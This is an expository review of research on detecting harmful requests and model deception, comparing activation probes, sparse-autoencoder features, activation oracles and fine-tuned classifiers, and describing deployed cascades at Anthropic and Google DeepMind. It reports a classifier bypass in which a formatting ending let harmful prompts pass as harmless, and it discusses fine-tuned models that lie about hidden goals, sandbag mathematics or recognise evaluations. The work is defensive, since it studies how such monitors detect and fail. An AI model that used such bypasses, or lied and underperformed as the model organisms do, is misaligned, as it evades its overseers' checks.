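They then translated this vector into words by inserting it into a prompt and recording which tokens the model predicted. At the best position, between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the training subject, depending on the model. They also added a scaled-up copy of the vector to the model's activations as it generated text. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model with a hidden preference for cats produced the phrase "a cozy cat coffee".

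An agent based on GPT-5 used these results to guess what each model had been fine-tuned for. After asking the models five more questions, it identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by always leaning towards baking. To test this, they replaced the activation's component along the trace with the original model's. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tried, and loss on ordinary web text fell in two of them. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace considerably, even at one unrelated text for every ten on the subject. At equal amounts, the agent no longer reliably identified the purpose of the fine-tuning. In some models the mixing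 also weakened what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Broad training to turn a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

Training a classifier on one kind of misuse is also narrow, so it may leave a similar trace, though the models that showed this trace were trained to write text rather than output labels. The trace would reveal the subject of the training, but less about how the classifier separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, because the average difference is the same vector for every text.

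### Whether readable inputs cost accuracy

A linear probe on raw activations is simple to compute but hard to read, since its weights refer to thousands of coordinates that mean nothing individually. The features of a sparse autoencoder are more readable inputs. The autoencoder rewrites an activation as

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + residual

where each d is a fixed direction and each f says how strongly that feature is active. Researchers describe a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A probe can then take the f's as its inputs in place of h.

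In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, 2024 work at Anthropic that they presented as preliminary, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues compared probes on dictionary features with probes on raw activations, using requests related to biological weapons. On synthetic prompts, feature probes did as well as raw-activation probes or slightly better when they used each feature's highest value over the prompt's tokens. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet, the larger of the two models tested. Features helped most clearly on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, where they reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

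The autoencoder did better after training on extra biology text, and the prompts needed the same conversation markers as the model's training data to get these results. The residual, the part of the activation that the features fail to explain, did about as well on its own, which complicates the idea that the features contain what matters. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the residual still contains remnants of each feature.

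The features also made very small classifiers possible. One decision tree used only features for dangerous pathogens, for spreading something through the air and for keeping a pathogen alive. People can check these trees quickly, but they were less accurate than logistic regression on the same features.

A much broader test found no general advantage for sparse autoencoder probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and probed layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data, and they tested whether including autoencoder probes among the options improved the final test score. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these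 probes slightly lowered average performance.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected readable features to help in harder conditions by steering the probe towards sensible concepts. They varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples and the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and saw no average improvement at any setting. When they flipped up to half of the labels at random, ordinary logistic regression on raw activations did at least as well as probes on readable features. It also generalized better on eight tasks with shifted test data, which contradicts Anthropic's result on translated prompts. Neither study isolates the cause of the disagreement. It may be that Anthropic trained its autoencoder on extra text about the concept, or that its probes used every token, while most of Kantamneni and colleagues' probes used the last one.

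Kantamneni and colleagues' probes became more accurate as they used more features, but a person can inspect 16 features far more easily than 128.

Two other papers from 2025 reported similar results. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes on raw activations generalized better to unfamiliar prompts than probes on autoencoder features, so the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared methods for detecting a large set of concepts with two Gemma-2 models. One of the best methods was to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it, and autoencoder features weren't competitive. This comparison puts autoencoders at a greater disadvantage than one in which a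 probe trains on their features, because autoencoders learn those features without labels.

### Using features to find flaws in the training data

Readable features may be more valuable for inspecting a dataset than for classifying. In Anthropic's bioweapons data, one feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a request for 2,000 words or italic headings. Many of the synthetic harmless prompts contained such instructions, so a probe trained on these data had learned to treat them as evidence that a request was harmless.

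Bricken and colleagues turned this into an attack. They added three different endings to each of 300 harmful prompts that the classifiers had flagged. One ending asked for an abstract of up to 150 words. Almost all of the 900 altered prompts then passed as harmless, both with the probe on raw activations and with the one on features, since both had learned from the same data. When the researchers instead used the largest weights on raw coordinates to look for weak points, they found phrases like "Thanks so much for your help!", which did not often get prompts past either classifier.

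Removing the formatting feature and retraining lowered the scores on most of the synthetic test sets but made no difference on the human-written prompts. A developer who relied only on the synthetic tests would have concluded that the feature was useful, because those tests contained the same flaw as the training data.

Autoencoders may not be necessary even for finding spurious cues and mislabelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues also used them to find both, but then got similar results with simpler methods. For a few tasks, they asked another language model, o1, to rank eight features by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks with shifted test data.

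An operator can therefore get the benefit without accepting a less accurate classifier. They can deploy a probe on raw activations and train a second one on readable features, from the same labels, only to look for cues that shouldn't matter. A classifier fine-tuned on those labels may well have learned the same cues. Testing it with the endings found through the features would take little effort, though Bricken and colleagues tried those endings only on probes.

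## Concepts that concern the model's own state

Text may not show whether a chatbot believes its own answer or thinks it is being tested, just as a question about a novelist's birthplace doesn't show which model has learned the answer. Fine-tuning a text classifier can't supply evidence that is missing from its input, and this is the strongest argument for reading activations.

### The same denial from two models

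Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built such a case in *Telling FIBS* from two fine-tuned versions of the language model Qwen3.6-27B. When asked about a particular hidden goal, both versions denied having it, but only one was lying. After the researchers removed the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure, a probe still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

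A classifier that receives only the text must give identical texts identical scores. If half of a set of identical denials are lies, its AUROC on that set is exactly 0.5, no matter how large the classifier is or how many labels it was trained on.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, states the principle more generally. A detector's input settles a claim about the model if the claim is true in every run that could have produced that input. Adding activations to the transcript rules out some of those runs, so it may settle further claims, but it can't help with a claim the transcript already settles.

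This describes what a perfect reader could work out from the text. A probe also benefits from the larger model's computation, so it can outperform a small text classifier without detecting any information that is missing from the text.

A text classifier trained on labelled denials from a single fixed model could learn which goals that model really has, but somebody would have to know those goals to write the labels. So activations should be most useful for detecting beliefs that nobody has labelled yet. The text may also include the reasoning a model writes before its answer, where the model sometimes states the belief outright.

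### Detecting with and without activations

A direct test of whether activations help is to compare two detectors on the same cases, one that uses activations and one that uses only text. The labels should come from a source other than the text, and both detectors should train on the same labels. The text detector should also receive any instructions that the monitored model received. Otherwise, it may perform worse because it lacks those instructions rather than because it lacks activations.

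Denamganaï lists three ways to create an internal state that is known in advance:

- Add a vector to the model's activations and leave the transcript unchanged.
- Give the model an instruction and delete it from the transcript that the detectors read.
- Fine-tune a hidden goal into the model.

The added vector ensures that a text detector performs at chance, but it may produce activations unlike any that occur in ordinary use. Deleted instructions are more natural, although an operator would normally have them. Fine-tuning is the closest to a goal that a model picks up during training, but researchers then have to show that the model holds the belief they tried to instil.

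Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) proposed a measure for such comparisons in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*:

boost = performance of a monitor that sees probe scores − performance of the same monitor without them

According to Denamganaï's summary, the boost was weak. It was negative on the one dataset where the visible text was enough to determine whether the model was telling the truth, so a probe score could add little except noise.

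### The first deception probes

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Their training data combined factual statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive. They cut the last five words from each statement and trained a linear probe on the activations of the last five remaining tokens. They scored each answer by averaging the probe's scores over the answer's tokens, and set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

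On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe separated deceptive from honest responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and could match the 96% figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary answers, instead of averaging each answer's scores first. Correcting this lowers recall to 73.2% but doesn't affect the AUROCs.

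The probe also responded to some scenarios that were merely about deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that the deception in their datasets was visible in the transcript or in the model's written reasoning. Their results therefore show that a probe can detect deception, but not that it can detect cases a text classifier would miss.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) covers harder cases. It includes seven kinds of lie, some from models told to lie and others from models fine-tuned to lie. Balanced accuracy was near chance in many settings. Every detector did worst where the transcript alone couldn't show the lie, which is where the argument for using activations is strongest.

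### Models trained to hide something

Such failures could come from the detectors or from the test models, which may not have believed the opposite of what they said. To separate these explanations, Cooney and colleagues first told 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about facts the models knew. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

They then fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide things, producing 13 test models. One kind assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English. Researchers call models with such implanted behaviours model organisms, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

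The table gives median results for three of the detectors. Cooney and colleagues trained the second on the token where a model answers "did you lie?". The third classifies the probabilities of a model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions that follow a possible lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
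|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the collapse comes from the thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. If a detector also flags 1% of honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it catches only 5% of lies. But both probes score a lie higher than an honest answer three times out of four.

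The fourth detector was a prompted classifier, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the transcript and the model's reasoning. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. The comparison favours it because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

They also instructed the original models to hide the user's gender, instead of fine-tuning them to do so. The "did you lie?" probe then scored 0.85, so training the behaviour into the weights probably caused its decline. Goldowsky-Dill's probe stayed near chance even with instructions, which suggests it doesn't detect this kind of lie.

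Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organization FAR.AI, later did much better on seven of these model organisms and an eighth of their own. They trained probes on a collection of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that takes in six layers and every token of the last exchange. To score a statement, they append the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compute

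score = probe's output after "Yes." − probe's output after "No."

The subtraction cancels whatever the rest of the conversation contributes equally to both outputs.

AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that hides its mathematical ability. The larger training set, the extra layers and the appended question could each explain part of the improvement over the earlier probes.

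However, a much simpler method did equally well. It asks the same question and compares the probabilities the model gives to the two answers:

self-report = log p("No") − log p("Yes")

The models usually output a denial of lying, but they assigned it a lower probability when it was false. This self-report score had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. A separate classifier can't compute the score, because doing so requires running the monitored model. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of access to the monitored model than for probes in particular.

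### Two tests that knowledge could solve

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran two further tests, and a well-informed text classifier might do well on both. In the first, they kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered with the same letter in all ten tries. They added a hint pointing to another answer and counted a reply as a lie if the model followed the hint. The transformer probe and the self-report both scored near the maximum on Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters. But the answer a capable model gives consistently is usually correct, so a text classifier with knowledge of the subject could often spot the lie from the letter alone.

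The second test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat their government's position. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned the labels by judging the text of the answers, so a text classifier that knows the facts can evidently recover the labels too. A probe could still help an operator whose only available models share the same censorship, which is the case the researchers have in mind.

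Both they and Cooney and colleagues used prompted models as text monitors, and neither group fine-tuned a text classifier on the labels used for its probes. Such a classifier would have to score at chance on identical denials, but it could narrow or close the gap with the probes on these two tests.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during tests. Asking the model whether it is being tested may introduce the idea, so Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for the distinction in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. They built one probe from pairs of very short dialogues. Both dialogues in a pair contain a question about whether the model is being evaluated, but the answer is "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. The probe's direction is the difference between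 the average activations for the two versions.

On a benchmark of test prompts and deployment prompts, this probe had an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23. Using the prompt's length gave 0.584, counting special characters gave 0.598, and a random direction gave 0.517. The probe's score is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of 80 layers on the same benchmark.

The labels record where a prompt came from, not how the model interpreted it. A fine-tuned text classifier could also learn to predict a prompt's origin, and predicting it from length and punctuation is a weak substitute for such a classifier. Test prompts tended to have more structure and formatting, and the probe misclassified some real users' mathematics questions as tests when they resembled benchmark problems. The model may also have taken those questions for tests, in which case the probe correctly described the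 model's interpretation despite disagreeing with the labels.

The probe labelled as tests 94% of prompts from one collection on deliberate underperformance and all prompts from another on insider trading. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models may recognize many safety evaluations as artificial. That would follow if the probe measures what the model takes the situation to be, but the result could also arise because these prompts share surface features with the benchmark's test prompts.

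An attempt to change behaviour gave the probe little support. When told to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Nguyen and colleagues added the probe directions to its activations and measured

recovery = (accuracy with the change − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

Recovery stayed below 5%, or about two percentage points of accuracy. It was 83% when a sentence added to the prompt suggested real deployment. Features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons reached 22%, so some of the effect may be disruption rather than a changed belief. The researchers suspect that the model doesn't use this representation to decide whether to underperform, since the instruction already told it what to do.

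### Cues in the text or a private state

A sceptic can argue that all these probes pick up cues in the text, since a model computes its activations from text. Obeso and colleagues' detectors of invented facts transferred well between models, which supports this view.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' training data raises the same suspicion. For nearly all the models they probed, other models or people wrote every transcript. The probes could learn to spot a contradiction in the text without learning anything about what the probed model believes.

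These probes also work when the text gives no clue, which is the best reply to the objection. Transfer shows that text is enough for some labels, but activations may still carry more information for others. The probes were trained on contradictions visible in the text, yet the two models that gave the same denial are evidence that activations do carry more information for some labels.

The eighth model organism's instructions specify whether the user is a paying business or a free user. With business users, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. With free users, it behaves like the original model. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to businesses and 2% of its denials to free users, although the weights and the topic of the question were the same for both groups. A text classifier could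 learn the rule from labelled examples that include the instructions, but nothing in the probe's training data indicated that the model is truthful with free users.

Fine-tuning exposes a model to its own hidden goal many times, so the activations might show that the subject is familiar rather than that the denial is false. The free-user result counts against the simplest form of this explanation, because the subject should be familiar there too. But AUROC for free users was still 0.75, so the probe tended to score denials of the model's own goal higher than its honest denials of other goals, and familiarity could account for that remaining difference. Another check would be to remove the direction and observe the model's behaviour, though correlated features complicate all such tests.

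### Why belief is hard to label

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to accept the claim, or have learned to produce the sentence without any belief about the sky's color. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold beliefs that contradict their supposed lies.

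Evidence for a belief can come from three sources:

- behaviour, such as what a model says or does in situations where it has no reason to hide the belief
- internals, such as autoencoder features that are active when the model answers
- the way the belief got there, such as a fact that training must have taught the model

The first two are forms of lie detection, which makes the evaluation circular. Researchers can label a lie only if they already have a way to detect it, so their test sets leave out the lies they can't detect, which might be most of the lies in a real deployment.

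Indirect questions help somewhat. Cooney and colleagues asked models that hide the user's gender to translate first-person sentences into French, which need masculine or feminine endings. An older model organism, trained to treat the user as female, still translated as if the user were a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues' own model organisms showed the trained gender in 60% of cases with one Qwen version and 78% with the other. A translation can use neutral phrasing, so 100% isn't a realistic target.

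When a probe disagrees with a label like this, researchers can't easily tell which is wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did poorly on the model that hides its mathematical ability, and they argue that the model may not believe it has that goal when simply asked. After they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The increase fits their explanation, but the example also puts evidence of the lie into the text. If researchers revise the labels whenever a probe fails, they can no longer use those labels to measure the probe.

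Intent is harder still, so Hollinsworth and colleagues leave it out and look only for statements that a model believes to be false. This excludes a model that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements, although an operator would probably want to catch it.

These problems limit both methods, since a fine-tuned classifier and a probe would train on the same doubtful labels. If one label in ten is wrong, even a perfect detector appears to be only 90% accurate. The source of the labels can also determine which method scores higher. Labels from a judge that reads the answers favour text classifiers, and labels from written reasoning favour monitors that read the reasoning.

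### Asking questions about activations

Fine-tuning and reading activations can also go together. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about activations. The oracle starts as a copy of the monitored model. Its prompt contains a few placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation v from the monitored model to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder:

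h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations of different sizes can be used. The oracle then generates a text answer.

They used LoRA for the open models and trained on about a million examples. In about 600,000 of them, the task was to give the words just before or after the place an activation came from. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions based on seven classification datasets, and 64,000 were questions about a model's instructions. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took about ten hours on one H100 GPU.

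Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on seven classification datasets held out of training. The questions included which language a sentence was in, whether its subject was singular or plural, and whether a headline was about Barack Obama. The oracle received a single activation from near the end of each text. Untrained copies of the models performed near chance, and oracles trained only on questions about instructions did worse than those given the full training. The oracles given the full training performed about equally well on activations from a quarter to three quarters of the way up the model, but much worse on activations from the first tenth.

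These results show that one oracle can apply concepts it never trained on, without any labels for them, but not how it compares with a linear probe trained on each concept. Denamganaï reports that linear probes were better at classifying activations than a related system by Sviatoslav Chalnev, which describes the same activations in words.

All seven datasets concern the text, so they don't test private states either. Karvonen and colleagues did test them, using the oracle without further training. On models fine-tuned to hide the user's gender, it identified the gender correctly 97% of the time from prompts that didn't reveal it. On models that hide a secret word, it was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. A linear probe would have needed labelled examples for each secret.

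An operator who uses an oracle gives up the simplicity of a linear probe, whose decision depends on one vector that researchers can compare with other directions or remove from the activations. An oracle's answer depends on billions of weights, and Karvonen and colleagues call the approach "black-box interpretability". They also report that the oracle is often wrong and answers even when its confidence is low. The wording of the question matters too. They wrote two questions for each hidden-secret task and used validation data to choose between them, so they still needed some labels.

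Unlike a linear probe, which has no store of facts, an oracle can also draw on its own knowledge. Asked whether a statement is true, it might decode the statement from the activation and then judge the facts itself, which reveals nothing about what the monitored model believes. Denamganaï cites work by Li and colleagues in which such systems often answered from their own knowledge, and in which the text alone was enough to solve the existing tests.

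Such errors can be hard to notice in fluent answers. Denamganaï tested a system trained to describe activations in enough detail for a second network to reconstruct them. The second network ranked a description of the right conversation above a description of another conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the rival description changed a single claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the network ranked the original higher only 60% of the time, which isn't clearly better than chance with 35 conversations.

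An oracle also takes far more computation than a linear probe, because a full language model has to process each question. An operator could question an oracle about a few suspicious messages, but questioning it about every token a chatbot writes would take too much computation.

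## Evidence from deployed classifiers

The test sets in the earlier comparisons contain many dangerous requests, mostly in short texts, and the monitored model stays the same. In production, perhaps one request in ten thousand is dangerous, and a prompt can run to a million tokens. The classifier may have to produce its result while the model is still writing. Developers also update the model, and some users try to avoid detection.

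Live traffic shows how often a classifier flags an exchange, but not how often it misses one it should have flagged, because nobody labels the millions of exchanges it lets through. Companies therefore combine flag rates from live traffic with detection rates from red-teaming, in which people try to get past a safeguard on the company's behalf. Nobody has shown that probes or fine-tuned classifiers can withstand attackers who adapt to them.

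### Anthropic's all-layer probe

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An exchange is the user's prompt plus the model's answer so far. The probe reads all the layers at once, which multiplies the compute it needs by the number of layers. It still uses a tiny fraction of the compute of even a small separate classifier.

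They compared the probe with two separate classifiers fine-tuned on the same kind of data. One started from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third of Haiku's size. They set each threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then scored about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used to train the classifiers.

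The probe let about 1.4% of the attacks through. It beat the smaller fine-tuned classifier and almost matched the one tuned from Haiku 4.5. As in other comparisons of this kind, the probe had the advantage of a larger model, so the near-tie doesn't show that freezing the weights did no harm. The probe was also trained on probabilities from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 itself, which could have helped it further, but the researchers report that ordinary yes-or-no labels worked about equally well.

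The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers. All three had the same false positive rate on general conversation, so a larger share of the probe's false alarms affected scientists and students. An operator who sets a threshold on average traffic would miss this unless they also measured false alarms separately for the users most likely to discuss the subject.

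### A loss for labels that cover the whole exchange

The probe must score every token, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one becomes dangerous later. Ordinary cross-entropy on every token would push the probability for the shared opening, and for chemistry questions in general, towards 0.5, because the same tokens occur once with each label.

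Cunningham and colleagues changed the loss in two ways. They first smooth the scores, replacing the score at token t with the average over the latest 16 tokens, written z̄ₜ. They then weight each token's loss by how dangerous the probe thinks the text is at that point:

aₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

loss = Σₜ aₜ × cross-entropy(label, sigmoid(z̄ₜ))

The sums start at token 16, where the first full window ends. The constant τ controls how concentrated the weights are. When τ is near zero, only the highest-scoring position counts, and when it is very large, all positions count equally. The researchers used τ = 1.

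Take an invented exchange with three positions whose smoothed scores are −4, −4 and 3. The last position gets 99.8% of the weight.

| Label of the exchange | Loss, all positions equal | Loss, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has done well, since its scores were low during the harmless opening and high at the end. Equal weights would still give it a large loss, nearly all of it from the opening. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm that would have cut off the answer, and the weighted loss is almost three times the equal-weight loss.

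Weighting by the absolute value of the score would not work, because it would give the confident −4 at the opening a large weight and so penalize the probe for a correct score.

In tests on the red-team exchanges, a probe trained with neither smoothing nor weighting let the most attacks through. Fewer got through with either one added, and fewest with both. The deployed probe uses an exponential moving average instead of the 16-token window, because the server then has to store only one number between tokens.

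### Why a probe and a fine-tuned classifier work well together

Averaging the scores of the probe and the classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 let fewer attacks through than either did alone. Averaging the scores of the two fine-tuned classifiers helped much less, even though it requires more computation.

Averaging helps most when classifiers make different mistakes. If two scores have errors of equal variance σ² and correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

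σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging removes only 5% of the variance when the correlation is 0.9, compared with 25% when it is 0.5. These correlations are hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the rankings of the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than those of the two fine-tuned classifiers.

The best mixing weights were chosen on the test data, which can make a combination look better than it is. The effect should be small here because equal weights did almost as well. It is less clear why the mistakes differ. The probe differs from the other two in its frozen weights, but also in the model it reads and its use of every layer. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 might complement the Haiku classifier just as well.

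### The system on live traffic

The final system is a cascade that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe on that model scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system decides from

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the classifier system in shadow mode, scoring live traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. In a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. If 100 of the million exchanges were dangerous, at least 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes.

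| System | Reads every exchange | Relative compute | Refused on live traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | Two fine-tuned classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | One fine-tuned classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade without a probe | A small fine-tuned classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | The probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

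Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% for the company's original system to 0.05%. However, the previous generation in the paper's table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused less often than the final system. The probe reduced compute, but these figures don't show that it reduced false alarms.

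The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but red-teaming found only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the previous generation's rate of 0.019. The systems also guarded different models. The red-teaming is therefore only weak evidence that the final system is stronger than the earlier ones, though it is good evidence that the system isn't dramatically weaker.

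Cunningham and colleagues' abstract for the ICLR conference gives different headline results, a 5.4-fold reduction in compute and a refusal rate of 0.036%. These are the January 2026 paper's results for the cascade without a probe.

### What a cascade costs

The cost formula from Anthropic's earlier study, C₁ + f × C₂, also applies here, with f as the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. For example, if a probe costs 0.1% as much to run as the monitored model, the second stage costs 25% as much, and the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, the total is 0.1% + 0.055 × 25% = 1.475%, or about 1.5%. These figures and the other rows below are hypothetical.

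| First stage | Its cost | Escalated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.1% | 1% | 0.35% |
| Probe | 0.1% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Probe | 0.1% | 10% | 2.6% |
| Small fine-tuned classifier | 8.3% | 10% | 10.8% |
| None, second stage reads everything | 0 | 100% | 25% |

When a probe screens traffic first, nearly all the cost comes from the second stage, so the total depends largely on the escalation threshold. A more accurate probe could save a lot because it could escalate less traffic without missing more cases, whereas a cheaper probe would save almost nothing.

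The same arithmetic explains the reduction in compute that Cunningham and colleagues report. If the Haiku classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the first stage of the cascade without a probe used about a third of a unit and escalated about 10%, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5%, for a total of 0.055. This is about an eightfold reduction, which matches what they measured. They also report a 40-fold reduction over the exchange classifier, but much of that came from a newer second-stage model and more efficient software.

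On the fixed set of red-team exchanges, a similar cascade outperformed the Haiku classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute. The deployed threshold escalates 5.5% of exchanges, so the saving over running the Haiku classifier on all traffic is closer to 18-fold. This assumes escalated exchanges are of average length. If longer exchanges are more likely to cross the threshold, f should be the share of tokens escalated, not the share of exchanges. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add roughly 1% to compute if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

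A cascade doesn't need a probe. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's safeguards as a fast classifier that checks whether content concerns a subject such as biology, followed by a second check that uses more compute if it does. A subject filter like this can run without access to activations, but it also sends every harmless biology question to the second check.

### Google DeepMind's probes and million-token prompts

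Kramár and colleagues built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to classify because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, which also resemble ordinary programming requests. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

The main problem was prompt length. The probes were trained mostly on short prompts, but the test prompts combined a request with large amounts of program code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of the long attacks, and an attention-weighted probe missed 88%.

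Attention weights fail at this length because the many ordinary tokens together outweigh the few that carry the dangerous request. Suppose ten tokens carry the request and each gets a thousand times the weight of an ordinary token. Those ten receive 91% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but 1.1% in a prompt of 900,000, where the score depends almost entirely on the harmless code.

The researchers' remedy is to compute the attention-weighted average within a sliding window of ten tokens and take the highest value over all windows:

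score = max over t of [ Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ ], with j from t − 9 to t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its attention weight. A dangerous passage is now weighted only against its immediate neighbours, however long the prompt is.

The table includes prompted Gemini models for comparison. The last column combines the error rates on nine kinds of test data, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily.

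| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Sliding-window probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
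| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |

The sliding-window probe performs nearly as well as the two better Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of their cost. However, Kramár and colleagues only prompted the Gemini models in the table, trying nine prompts in all, and did not fine-tune any of them, so the result doesn't show how a fine-tuned Gemini would have compared.

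A single weighted error can also hide a serious failure. The ordinary attention probe misses 88% of long attacks, yet its weighted error is lower than Flash Lite's. An operator whose users send long documents would need to check the miss rate on long attacks separately.

The moving average made the opposite error, flagging 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Anthropic's probe also uses a moving average, but its training includes smoothing. The researchers cut the exchanges in the red-team comparison to 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how their probe would perform on prompts fifty times longer.

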